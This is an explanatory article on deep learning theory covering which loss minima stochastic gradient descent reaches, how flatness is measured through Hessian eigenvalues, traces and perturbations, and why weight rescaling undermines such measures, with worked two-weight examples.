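# Which minima stochastic gradient descent reaches: basin volume, width and flatness

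## What a minimum, a basin and training noise are

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs match a set of examples, such as labeled photographs. Many networks have more weights than examples, so many different weight settings fit the examples equally well. It matters which of these settings training reaches, because two settings that fit the same examples can produce very different outputs on other data. Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that the shape of the error around a setting, especially how steeply the error rises as the weights change, influences where training stops and how well the network handles new data. Both claims are still disputed.

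### Training loss, steps and noise

Suppose there are N training examples, and write ℓᵢ(w) for the network's error on example i when its weights are w. The training loss is the average of these errors:

L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w)

One can think of L as the height of a landscape over weight space, though this space has one dimension per weight, which can mean millions. A minimum is a weight setting with the lowest training loss in its neighbourhood. The gradient ∇L(w) collects the slopes of the landscape at w and points uphill, so the simplest way to train is to step repeatedly the other way:

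w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Here η is the step size, or learning rate. This procedure, full-batch gradient descent, needs a pass over all N examples for every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is cheaper. Each step draws a random minibatch of B examples and averages the gradient over those alone:

w ← w − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with i running over the minibatch

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, put the usual B at between 32 and 512.

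Training noise is the difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Theory of Deep Learning IIb*, write SGD as full-batch descent plus this noise, which averages to zero over the random draw. Its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. Each step multiplies the noise by the learning rate η, which adds variance proportional to η²/B. A given stretch of descent takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the variance added over the stretch is proportional to η/B, the noise scale. This is a first approximation, because the noise also depends on the weights. For example, if the network fits every example exactly under a squared error, each example's gradient ∇ℓᵢ is zero, and so is the noise.

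Generalisation is a model's performance on data not used in training. For a classifier, researchers usually report it as accuracy on a test set.

### Why the solutions form a continuum

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by weights u and v and adds the products. If its only training example has inputs (1, 1) and target 1, every pair with u + v = 1 fits perfectly, so the solutions form a line. On the new input (1, 0), the model outputs u, which can be any number along this line.

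*The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proves more generally that, for squared error and smooth networks with n weights and d examples, the weight settings that fit every example exactly form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions, if any exist. Each example requires the network's output to equal its target, and this equation normally removes one dimension from weight space. Some datasets are exceptions, but an arbitrarily small change to the data is enough to make the result hold. The surface is certain to exist in a suitable network whose last hidden layer has at least d units.

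The same count governs curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. For the loss ½(output − target)², averaged over the examples, the Hessian at a zero-loss point reduces to

H = (1/d) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on example i. A move at right angles to all d of these gradients changes no output to first order, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Hence Cooper's second result: d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The picture of a minimum as the bottom of an isolated bowl is wrong for such networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give connected sets of minimisers as the typical case when weights far outnumber the data.

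The theorem only loosely describes real classifiers. Most are trained on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises low probability on the right label and never reaches zero, as *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) points out. In practice, a "solution" is therefore a setting of the weights with loss below some small cutoff, or one that gets every training label right. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a network with 269,722 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Requiring ten exact outputs per image would give 500,000 equations, more than there are weights. The network still labelled every training image correctly, because a correct label only requires the right output to be larger than the others. That requirement is a set of inequalities,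 whose solutions fill solid regions of weight space instead of the thin surface that equations would leave.

Solutions that fit the training data perfectly can differ widely on new data. In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues also fitted a linear model of similar size, with 298,369 weights. Both models were perfect on the training images, but the network scored 92% on test images and the linear model 49%. A more controlled comparison, on photographs of house numbers, used one architecture and one set of starting weights. Ordinary training gave 97.1% test accuracy. When the team added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a further set of images, the resulting network had 28.2% test accuracy. Both networks had 100% training accuracy. The second is a poisoned minimum, and it shows that the same network can also reach bad solutions.

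### A network with two weights

The smallest network in which the geometry shows up has one input, one hidden unit and one output. It multiplies its input by a and then by b. With a single training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is

L(a,b) = ½(ab − 1)²

Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies the wider family in which the loss is any suitable function of the product of two weights. Here the minima form the curve ab = 1, which passes through (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼), together with a mirror image where both weights are negative. The slopes are (ab − 1)b in the direction of a and (ab − 1)a in the direction of b. Differentiating once more and setting ab = 1 gives the Hessian

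| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b² | 1 |
| b | 1 | a² |

The determinant of this matrix is a²b² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0. The other is the sum of the diagonal entries, a² + b². Two weights and one example therefore give one flat direction and one curved direction, matching Cooper's count. The flat direction runs along the curve of minima, and the curved direction is perpendicular to it. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) proves a similar result for the case where one or both weights are vectors. The largest eigenvalue at a global minimum is then the sum of the two squared lengths, and the smallest is 0.

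The minima lie along a valley with a level floor and varying width. At a distance t from the floor, measured straight across, the loss is about ½(a² + b²)t². It stays below 0.005 when |t| is less than about 0.1/√(a² + b²), so the low-loss region is about 0.2/√(a² + b²) wide. That width is about 0.14 at (1, 1), where the curvature is 2, and about 0.05 at (4, ¼), where the curvature is about 16. It keeps shrinking toward zero farther out along the valley.

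All these minima compute the same function, since the output equals the input wherever ab = 1. In this two-weight network, (1, 1) and (4, ¼) therefore generalise equally well even though they differ in width.

Training on a single example produces no minibatch noise. Suppose we replace that example with two, both with input 1, one with target 1.2 and the other with target 0.8. This only adds a constant 0.02 to the average loss, so the valley does not move. But on the valley floor, where the full gradient is zero, a minibatch of one example now has a gradient of ±0.2·(b, a). These minibatch gradients point straight across the valley, and they are larger where the valley is narrower. Their length is about 0.28 at (1, 1) and 0.80 at (4, ¼).

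If the target is 0 instead, the example shows why Cooper's theorem needs its clause about small changes to the data. The zero-loss set is then the two axes, which cross at the origin, so it is not a smooth curve there. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows a singular point of this kind in a two-layer linear network and proves that training a smooth network almost never encounters one. ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, add kinks to the landscape, but these also occupy no volume.

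### Basins and basins of attraction

A basin is the connected region around a minimum in which training loss stays below a stated threshold. In the two-weight network with a threshold of 0.005, the basin of (1, 1) is the curved strip between ab = 0.9 and ab = 1.1 where both weights are positive. It also contains (4, ¼). The mirror-image strip is a separate basin if the threshold is at most ½, the loss at the origin. Above that, the two merge. The number and size of basins are therefore defined only for a given threshold. Huang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, and so did *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), except on modular arithmetic, where losses are much lower and it used 0.01.

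A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which noiseless descent leads to that minimum, in the limit of very small steps. Wu, Zhu and E (2017) took the idea from dynamical systems theory in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning*. With two weights, the basin can be worked out exactly. An identity in Gan's analysis shows that, for this loss, each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². For tiny η, that factor is so close to 1 that a² − b² stays almost constant. Descent from each starting point therefore follows a curve of constant a² − b² until it reaches the valley floor.

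The minimum (1, 1) therefore attracts only the points with a = b > 0. Its basin of attraction includes (3, 3), where the loss is 32, but not (4, ¼), where the loss is zero, even though (4, ¼) lies in the same basin as (1, 1). This basin of attraction is a half-line, so it has no area. The basin of attraction of every other single minimum on the curve also has no area. The positive branch as a whole does attract a region with area, the half-plane a + b > 0. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing each basin of attraction with the whole set of lowest points inside it.

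Much of the literature switches between the two notions. Wu and colleagues argued that good minima have far larger basins of attraction than bad ones, but estimated those volumes from the Hessian, which describes the loss only close to the minimum. Huang and colleagues reasoned about where a random search would land, which concerns basins of attraction, but measured the region where the loss is below 0.1. They said they chose this region because its volume is easy to compute. The two volumes may well be correlated in large networks, but this doesn't follow from their definitions.

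### From "flat minima" to the large-batch debate

The term "flat minimum" comes from Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who used it in the title of a 1994 conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and set out the full theory in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant.

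Intuitively, small errors in the weights raise the loss very little at a flat minimum. New data shift the loss landscape slightly, which has much the same effect as a small error in the weights, so the loss on new data should also stay low. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber made the case in terms of description length, since weights that need less precision take fewer bits to write down.

They did not think ordinary training found such places, and wrote that it "runs away from flat ranges in weight space". Their algorithm added a penalty to the loss that pushed the weights towards large flat boxes. They dismissed the less demanding plan of running plain gradient descent several times and keeping the flattest result. Their tests were tiny by later standards. One had 200 training points, and others tried to predict the German stock index.

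Two decades later, Keskar and colleagues reversed the claim, reporting that small minibatches lead to flat minima unaided, while large ones lead to sharp minima and worse test accuracy. They attributed the difference to the training noise. Replies followed within a year. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) found that large-batch runs were less accurate because they made fewer updates. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that Goyal and colleagues trained with minibatches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy. These replies weaken the link between batch size and generalisation, but leave open whether flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

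The debate was confused partly because it treated three questions as one: which minima the optimiser can settle at, which it tends to reach, and which generalise. In the two-weight network, these questions have different answers. By the classical condition, full-batch gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is below 2/η. With η = 0.5 that limit is 4, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (4, ¼). With a tiny step size it can settle at either, and which one it reaches depends on the starting point. Starting at (3, 3) leads to (1, 1), while starting near (3.99, 0) leads to (4, ¼). The two minima generalise equally well.

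Wu and colleagues had already separated the question of what distinguishes good minima from the question of why optimisers reach them, and they disagreed with the emphasis on noise in answering the second. When they trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, SGD beat full-batch descent by at most about 1.5 percentage points of test accuracy. That gap is small compared with the gap between an ordinary solution and one no better than guessing. They attributed the larger gap to the landscape itself. Zhang and colleagues conjectured instead that the noise makes SGD concentrate on minima of large volume. Neither view implies that flatness causes good generalisation. The familiar argument that SGD generalises because it finds flat minima, and flat minima generalise, requires both premises to hold for the same measure of flatness.

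## Measuring flatness from curvature and from perturbed loss

Flatness has no single definition. Some researchers measure the curvature at a point, while others move the weights and record how much the loss rises. Both approaches rest on the same expansion. If the weights move from w by a small displacement δ, then

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian at w. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the last term changes the loss. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₙ be the eigenvalues of H, so that λ₁ is the largest curvature, λmax. If cᵢ is the component of δ along the i-th principal direction, the rise in loss is

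L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

Suppose δ can point anywhere but its length is at most ρ. The loss rises most when the whole length goes into the steepest direction, so c₁ = ρ and the other components are zero:

worst-case rise ≈ ½ρ²λmax

Now suppose each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Rotating such noise does not change its distribution, so every cᵢ has variance σ², and

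average rise ≈ ½σ²(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) = ½σ² × trace

In the two-weight network, λmax and the trace are both a² + b² on the valley floor, which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16.06 at (4, ¼). With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.010 at the first point and 0.080 at the second. The exact maxima are 0.0107 and 0.0806, so the approximation is good at this radius. For noise with σ = 0.1, the exact average rise is ½σ²(a² + b²) + ½σ⁴. This almost equals the worst-case formula's value at each point, because the second term adds only 0.00005.

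Random noise with standard deviation σ on each of a network's n weights has a typical length of σ√n. At equal length ρ, the average rise in loss from random noise is therefore ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue, trace/n, while the worst-case rise depends on the largest eigenvalue. In a large network where most curvatures are near zero, a random move hardly raises the loss, even if a move of the same length in the worst direction raises it a lot.

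### Computing the largest eigenvalue

Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, count about 11.7 million weights in ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Its Hessian therefore has about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ entries, too many to store. But λmax only requires the product of H with one vector at a time. The usual method, power iteration, goes as follows:

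1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per weight, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L on a chosen set of examples.
3. Take the inner product of ∇L and v, which is a single number, and differentiate it with respect to the weights while holding v fixed. The result is Hv.
4. Divide Hv by its length to get the next v, and go back to step 3.
5. After several rounds, report vᵀHv as the estimate of λmax.

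*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used software package for these measurements, reports that each product takes about as much computation as one gradient. The method works because every round multiplies the component of v along the i-th principal direction by λᵢ, so the steepest direction comes to dominate. After T rounds, the ratio of the second component to the first has been multiplied by (λ₂/λ₁)ᵀ. *S2AP* (2025), a paper on pruning networks, stops after ten rounds, which makes this factor about 0.001 if λ₂ is half of λ₁, but 0.35 if λ₂ is nine tenths of it.

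Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. The quantity vᵀHv keeps the sign, but some researchers report the length of Hv, which loses it. The sign matters most early in training. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) found that large negative eigenvalues dominate at the random starting point. In a ResNet-32, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, they had disappeared after 400 steps.

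### Computing the trace

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, and Hutchinson's method estimates it without computing them one by one. The method draws a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and computes vᵀHv. Each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by vᵢ² = 1, and each off-diagonal entry by vᵢvⱼ, which averages to zero. The mean over many draws therefore approaches the trace. At (4, ¼), the draws (1, 1) and (1, −1) give 18.06 and 14.06, which average to the trace, 16.06. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) divides the estimate by the number of weights to estimate the mean eigenvalue.

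Positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the trace. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) therefore treats it as a valid measure of sharpness where all eigenvalues are positive (zeros are also acceptable). This condition can fail in practice. When Ghorbani and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the positive eigenvalues at the end of training summed to 0.449 in their units and the negative ones to −0.434. The trace would be about 0.015, which would make a strongly curved point look almost flat.

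The trace also depends on the network's confidence. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived it exactly for the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, when an averaging step and a softmax follow that layer. (A softmax turns the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities.) For one example the trace is

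‖φ‖² × Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where φ is the averaged input to the layer and pⱼ is the probability of class j. With two classes, raising the right label's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the sum from 0.18 to about 0.02. The layer then reads nine times flatter, although the predicted label is the same. The formula avoids random draws, but it covers one layer only.

The trace of H² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Together with the trace of H, it gives an upper bound on λmax of μ + s√(n − 1), where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eigenvalues. Omae and colleagues use this bound because they can write it as an explicit formula for a binary classifier with one hidden layer. The bound is exact if one eigenvalue is positive and the rest are zero, as in the two-weight network. If ten eigenvalues are large and equal, it overstates λmax by a factor of about √10.

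### Why the determinant needs a cutoff

The determinant of the Hessian H is the product of all its eigenvalues. Where the quadratic approximation holds, the region with loss below a threshold is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√det H. But a single flat direction of the kind Cooper counted makes the determinant zero, so it can't be used to tell (1, 1) from (4, ¼).

Another measure is the geometric mean of only the k largest eigenvalues, (λ₁λ₂…λₖ)^(1/k). Power iteration can find these eigenvalues one at a time if each new run removes the directions already found. The weakness of this measure is that the choice of k can change which of two minima counts as flatter.

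### Perturbing the weights

Keskar and colleagues introduced the best-known worst-case measure. They let each weight wᵢ move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1) in either direction, searched this box for the highest loss, and reported

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

The search ran for only ten iterations of a standard algorithm because each evaluation of the loss took a lot of computation. An incomplete search can miss the true maximum, so the resulting number is a lower bound on the worst case.

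Other researchers instead measure the worst-case loss inside a ball around the weights, and the training method sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is based on this measure. As Omae and colleagues describe it, SAM looks near the current weights for the perturbation that raises the loss most, then reduces that worst-case loss. The standard search is a single step of length ρ along the gradient. In the two-weight network, the gradient just off the valley floor points straight across the valley, so one step closely approximates the worst direction. In larger networks, the gradient is usually a mixture of steep directions.

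The shape of the perturbation set matters too. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) compares the Euclidean ball with a spectral ball, which limits each weight matrix's perturbation by the most it can stretch any vector. In the two-weight network, each weight is a 1 × 1 matrix, so the spectral ball is a square. The choice changes how much sharper (4, ¼) appears to be:

| Measure | (1, 1) | (4, ¼) | Ratio |
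|---|---|---|---|
| λmax or trace | 2 | 16.06 | 8.0 |
| Average rise, Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 8.0 |
| Worst-case rise, Euclidean ball, ρ = 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.081 | 7.5 |
| Worst-case rise, spectral ball, ρ = 0.1 | 0.022 | 0.095 | 4.3 |
| Worst-case rise, Keskar's box, ε = 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.236 | 2.4 |

The box narrows the gap because it lets larger weights move further, and at (4, ¼) the loss is less sensitive to the larger weight. The two minima compute the same function, so none of these ratios reflects a difference in generalisation. They come from how the weights are scaled, a problem covered in its own section below.

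Measured sharpness also depends on the radius. If the loss were exactly quadratic, halving the radius would divide the rise in loss by four. Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness at ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.0005. For a shallow convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the small-batch solution's sharpness fell from 28.6 to 7.1 at the smaller radius, about a quarter of its value, while the large-batch solution's fell from 707 to 227, about a third. A deeper network's large-batch solution fell from 925 to 175, less than a fifth. The large-batch solutions were sharper at both radii in all six networks, but by how much depended on the radius. In a small fully connected network, the large-batch solution was 167 times as sharp as the small-batch one at the larger radius and 70 times as sharp at the smaller one.

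Keskar and colleagues also repeated the search in random 100-dimensional subspaces. For the deeper network's large-batch solution, the measured sharpness fell from 925 to 25 at the larger radius. They concluded that the loss rises steeply along only about 5% of the dimensions of weight space and stays relatively flat along the rest.

Measuring the loss within a finite radius can also detect a rise that doesn't show up in the curvature. If the target in the two-weight network is 0, the loss is ½(ab)² and every second derivative at the origin is zero. All the curvature measures are therefore zero, yet the loss can still rise by ρ⁴/8 within a distance ρ. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) therefore uses finite-scale versions of the trace and the largest eigenvalue, after adjusting for the sizes of the weights. For the trace, it averages the loss increase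 under Gaussian noise of scale σ and divides by σ². For the largest eigenvalue, it tries many directions, improves them by gradient ascent, and keeps the largest value found. As σ goes to zero, these measures approach the corresponding curvatures, up to a constant factor for the trace.

Away from a minimum, the gradient term no longer vanishes and can add as much as ρ‖∇L‖ to the worst-case rise in loss. At a small radius ρ, this can exceed the curvature term. The gradient term averages to zero under Gaussian noise, because opposite moves are equally likely. This is a practical advantage of the average-case measure, since training rarely stops exactly at a minimum.

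### What the spectrum looks like

Nearly all the eigenvalues of a network's Hessian are typically close to zero, and a few outliers are much larger. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, computed all the eigenvalues exactly for networks with a few thousand weights. When they trained a small classifier on 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters of artificial data, the number of large eigenvalues equaled the number of classes. Large-batch training produced the same number of outliers as small-batch training, but they were larger.

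Calculating the eigenvalues of H exactly isn't feasible for millions of weights, so later studies used the Lanczos algorithm. It starts with a random vector, multiplies repeatedly by H, and uses the results to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 multiplications per starting vector and checked the method against an exact calculation on a network with 15,910 weights. Too few multiplications give misleading results. In a synthetic test from *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019), a short run missed some outlying eigenvalues completely.

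Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, found the same two-part structure in VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. The number of outliers was again roughly the number of classes. Ghorbani and colleagues found that more than 99.99% of eigenvalues were close to zero through almost all of training, but that the outliers were prominent only in networks without batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network using their mean and variance over the current minibatch.

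To see where the outliers come from, it helps to split the Hessian into two terms:

H = G + R

The Gauss–Newton matrix G combines the first derivatives of the logits with the curvature of the loss as a function of those logits. The remainder R combines the second derivatives of the logits with the prediction errors. Papyan found that the outliers came only from G, while most of the bulk came from R. In *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, Papyan (2019) then traced the outliers to the classes. The logit derivatives in G, suitably weighted, cluster around one mean vector per class. With C classes, these means contribute a matrix with at most C nonzero eigenvalues, which are much larger than the rest because the clusters are tight.

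The many small eigenvalues in the bulk can together affect the trace, though they don't change λmax. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, Ghorbani and colleagues found that eigenvalues in a small interval around zero made up almost half the sum of the absolute values of all eigenvalues. If the small eigenvalues have both signs, some of this contribution cancels in the trace.

λmax and the trace can rank two minima in opposite orders. Suppose minimum A has one eigenvalue of 100 and a million of 0.0001, while minimum B has one of 50 and a million of 0.0003. Then A has twice the λmax of B but a smaller trace (200 compared with 350). The worst small perturbation therefore raises the loss more at A, while random noise raises it more at B. The geometric mean of the top k eigenvalues ranks A as sharper when k = 1 but B as sharper when k = 2, where it is 0.10 for A and 0.12 for B.

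### The Fisher matrix as a stand-in

Some researchers replace the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. For a network that assigns probability p(y|x) to label y on input x, it is

F = average of s sᵀ, with s = ∇ log p(y|x)

where the average runs over the inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own probabilities. With a softmax and cross-entropy loss, F equals G exactly. The reason is that the curvature of this loss with respect to the logits equals the covariance of a label drawn from those probabilities. So F agrees with the Hessian when the remainder R is zero.

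*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) gives the usual conditions for this: a local minimum and a well-calibrated model, meaning that its probabilities match how often each label occurs. The prediction errors in R then average out. Sagun and colleagues had argued that R becomes negligible late in training, but in Papyan's measurements R was never negligible and was sometimes larger than G. Because the outliers come from G, the Fisher matrix should still give a reasonable estimate of λmax in such networks, but it can miss much of the bulk.

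In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, each logit is a piecewise linear function of any single weight when the others stay fixed. The diagonal entries of R are therefore zero away from the kinks, so F and H have the same trace there even if their spectra differ. The same is true of the two-weight network, whose output ab is linear in a and linear in b.

A common shortcut uses the labels in the dataset instead of labels drawn from the model. This gives the average outer product of the ordinary loss gradients, often called the empirical Fisher, which can be far too small. For the earlier pair of examples with targets 1.2 and 0.8, the gradients on the valley floor are ±0.2·(b, a), so the empirical Fisher is 0.04 times the Hessian. Using the squared loss amounts to assuming that targets vary around the output with variance 1, but here the variance is 0.04. If the model used the right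 variance, the two matrices would agree. If both targets were 1, the empirical Fisher would be zero at every minimum, however sharp.

### How data and batch normalisation change the reading

Estimating λmax from a small sample of data tends to give too large a value, because the largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never greater than the average of their largest eigenvalues. Suppose there are two examples, each with curvature 2 along its own direction, and the two directions are perpendicular. Either example alone gives λmax = 2, but the average loss has λmax = 1. The trace is 2 in every case. A random sample estimates the trace without bias because the trace of an average is the average of the traces.

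The choice of data matters as much as the amount. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* uses the full training set, and *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* uses a fixed set of held-out minibatches. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) uses the CIFAR-100 test images and reports a λmax of 365.78 for a ResNet-18 trained with SGD and 200.72 for one trained with SAM. These values describe the test loss, and Papyan found that training and test Hessians clearly differ in size, so 365.78 should not be compared with the 2/η limit on step size, which concerns the training loss.

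Batch normalisation complicates the measurement further. It makes each example's loss depend on the other examples in its minibatch, so the Hessian depends on how the data is grouped. Ghorbani and colleagues compared two ResNet-32 networks that differed only in whether batch normalisation used minibatch or full-dataset statistics. The largest eigenvalues were roughly equal throughout training, so λmax alone would not have distinguished the two networks. But the full-dataset version had strong outliers relative to the rest of its spectrum and trained much more slowly.

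Whether batch normalisation makes a network flatter depends on the network's depth and the measure of flatness. Yao and colleagues removed batch normalisation from networks of several depths trained on CIFAR-10. At 20 layers, the largest eigenvalue at the end of training was about 100 without it and 150 with it. At 32 layers, the trace rose to about 10,000 without it, against 2,000 with it. Ghorbani and colleagues reported that batch normalisation suppresses outlier eigenvalues, but they measured the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the K-th largest, where K is the number of classes. That ratio can fall even if the largest eigenvalue rises, so the 20-layer result doesn't contradict theirs.

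The two teams disagree about the effect of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Yao and colleagues found that removing these connections raised the Hessian trace at every depth they tried, including 32 layers. Ghorbani and colleagues found that a ResNet-32 without them had eigenvalues closer to zero. Both teams used CIFAR-10. The results may conflict because the teams used different training settings or measured at different times, but neither paper settles it.

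## Why rescaled weights undermine flatness measures, and attempted repairs

In the two-weight network, the minima (1, 1) and (4, ¼) compute the same function, yet their sharpness is 2 and about 16.1, measured by either the trace or the largest eigenvalue. A measure that explains generalisation should give both the same value. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that ReLU networks in general have this problem and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the principle behind their objection, that a quantity which changes while the network's function stays the same describes the chosen weights and not the learned function.

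### The rescaling construction

Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. For a network with one hidden layer, the construction uses this fact as follows:

1. Multiply all first-layer weights θ₁ by α and divide all second-layer weights θ₂ by α. The two changes cancel on every input, so L(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = L(θ₁, θ₂).
2. Differentiate this identity twice. At the new weights, Hessian entries for pairs of first-layer weights are 1/α² times the old ones. Entries for pairs of second-layer weights are α² times the old ones, and mixed entries stay the same.
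3. Pick a positive diagonal entry γ of the old Hessian. One exists at any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero. If γ belongs to the first layer, it becomes γ/α², which grows without limit as α shrinks. If it belongs to the second layer, let α grow instead.
4. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so it grows without limit too, and so does the trace.

With α = 4, (1, 1) moves to (4, ¼), and the diagonal entries change from 1 and 1 to 1/16 and 16. With α = 1,000, the sharpness is about a million. So if one minimum generalises better than another, rescaling can make it the sharper of the two without changing how well it generalises.

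Counting many sharp directions instead of one doesn't avoid the problem in deeper networks. Dinh and colleagues divide the weights of every layer except the smallest by β, and multiply the smallest layer by whatever power of β cancels this. If the Hessian has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has m weights, at least r − m eigenvalues then grow past any bound. (This says nothing about the two-weight network, where r and m are both 1.)

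The worst-case loss within a fixed radius ρ also fails. We can choose α so that the first layer's weight vector has length ρ. The ball around the new weights then contains a point where the whole first layer is zero and the output is constant, so the worst-case loss is at least that of the best constant output. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.1, the ball around (0.1, 10) contains (0, 10), where the loss is ½, while the worst-case loss around (1, 1) is 0.011. The same argument works for Keskar's box, but Dinh and colleagues found no similar argument for the version that searches a random subspace.

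However, rescaling can't make a ReLU minimum arbitrarily flat. If t₁ and t₂ are the sums of the diagonal entries for the two layers, the trace after rescaling is t₁/α² + α²t₂, which is at least 2√(t₁t₂). In the two-weight network this bound is 2, so (1, 1) is the flattest copy. The construction therefore refutes the claim that sharp minima generalise badly, but not that very flat ones generalise well.

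Networks with weight normalisation lack even that lower bound. This technique writes each weight vector as s·v/‖v‖, so multiplying v by a positive constant c leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to v by c². Every minimum therefore has copies that are arbitrarily flat or sharp with respect to v. The same is true of the weights that feed into batch normalisation.

Dinh and colleagues also considered an arbitrary smooth change of coordinates with Jacobian J, which turns the Hessian H at a minimum into JᵀHJ and can alter the relative flatness of any finite set of minima. This is a weaker objection to flatness measures in practice, because it changes the coordinates in which training takes place and so compares two training problems instead of two points in the same problem.

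### Which symmetries cause the damage

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, generalised the result. They consider any symmetry that moves the weights from θ to e^(λA)θ without changing the loss on any example, where A is a fixed symmetric matrix and λ is any real number. Their Lemma 1 states that if AH is not zero, the trace of the Hessian is unbounded as |λ| grows. To see why at a minimum, choose coordinates in which A is diagonal with entries aᵢ. The symmetry stretches coordinate i by e^(λaᵢ), which divides the corresponding curvature by the square of that factor:

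trace(λ) = Σᵢ e^(−2λaᵢ) Hᵢᵢ

If Hᵢᵢ is positive for some i with aᵢ ≠ 0, its term in the trace grows without bound as λ goes to plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of aᵢ. In the two-weight network, A has diagonal entries 1 and −1, and the trace starting from (1, 1) is e^(2λ) + e^(−2λ).

The main example of Xu and colleagues is a deep linear network, which has no ReLUs, so one can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers without changing the network's output. Attention layers in transformers have a similar freedom, because their query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that sharpness measures for transformers must therefore account for more than rescaling.

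*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) lists permutations of hidden units and sign flips alongside positive scaling. Permutations and sign flips only reorder weights or change their signs, so they don't change the Hessian's eigenvalues. Symmetries that stretch weight space, such as positive scaling, can change the eigenvalues and so undermine flatness measures.

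### Curvature falls as confidence rises

Flatness measures have a second defect, unrelated to function-preserving symmetries. Cross-entropy curvature depends on the model's confidence, as the trace formula of Taleghani and colleagues has already shown. With two classes, the relevant factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. It falls from 0.0099 at p = 0.99 to 0.0001 at p = 0.9999.

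Doubling the final layer's weights produces this change, since it doubles the logit and so squares the odds, from 99:1 to about 9,800:1. The curvature with respect to the final layer falls about a hundredfold. The Gauss–Newton curvature with respect to earlier layers falls to about 4% of its old value. It falls less because the logit becomes twice as sensitive to those layers' weights, which offsets the drop by a factor of four. Test accuracy doesn't change.

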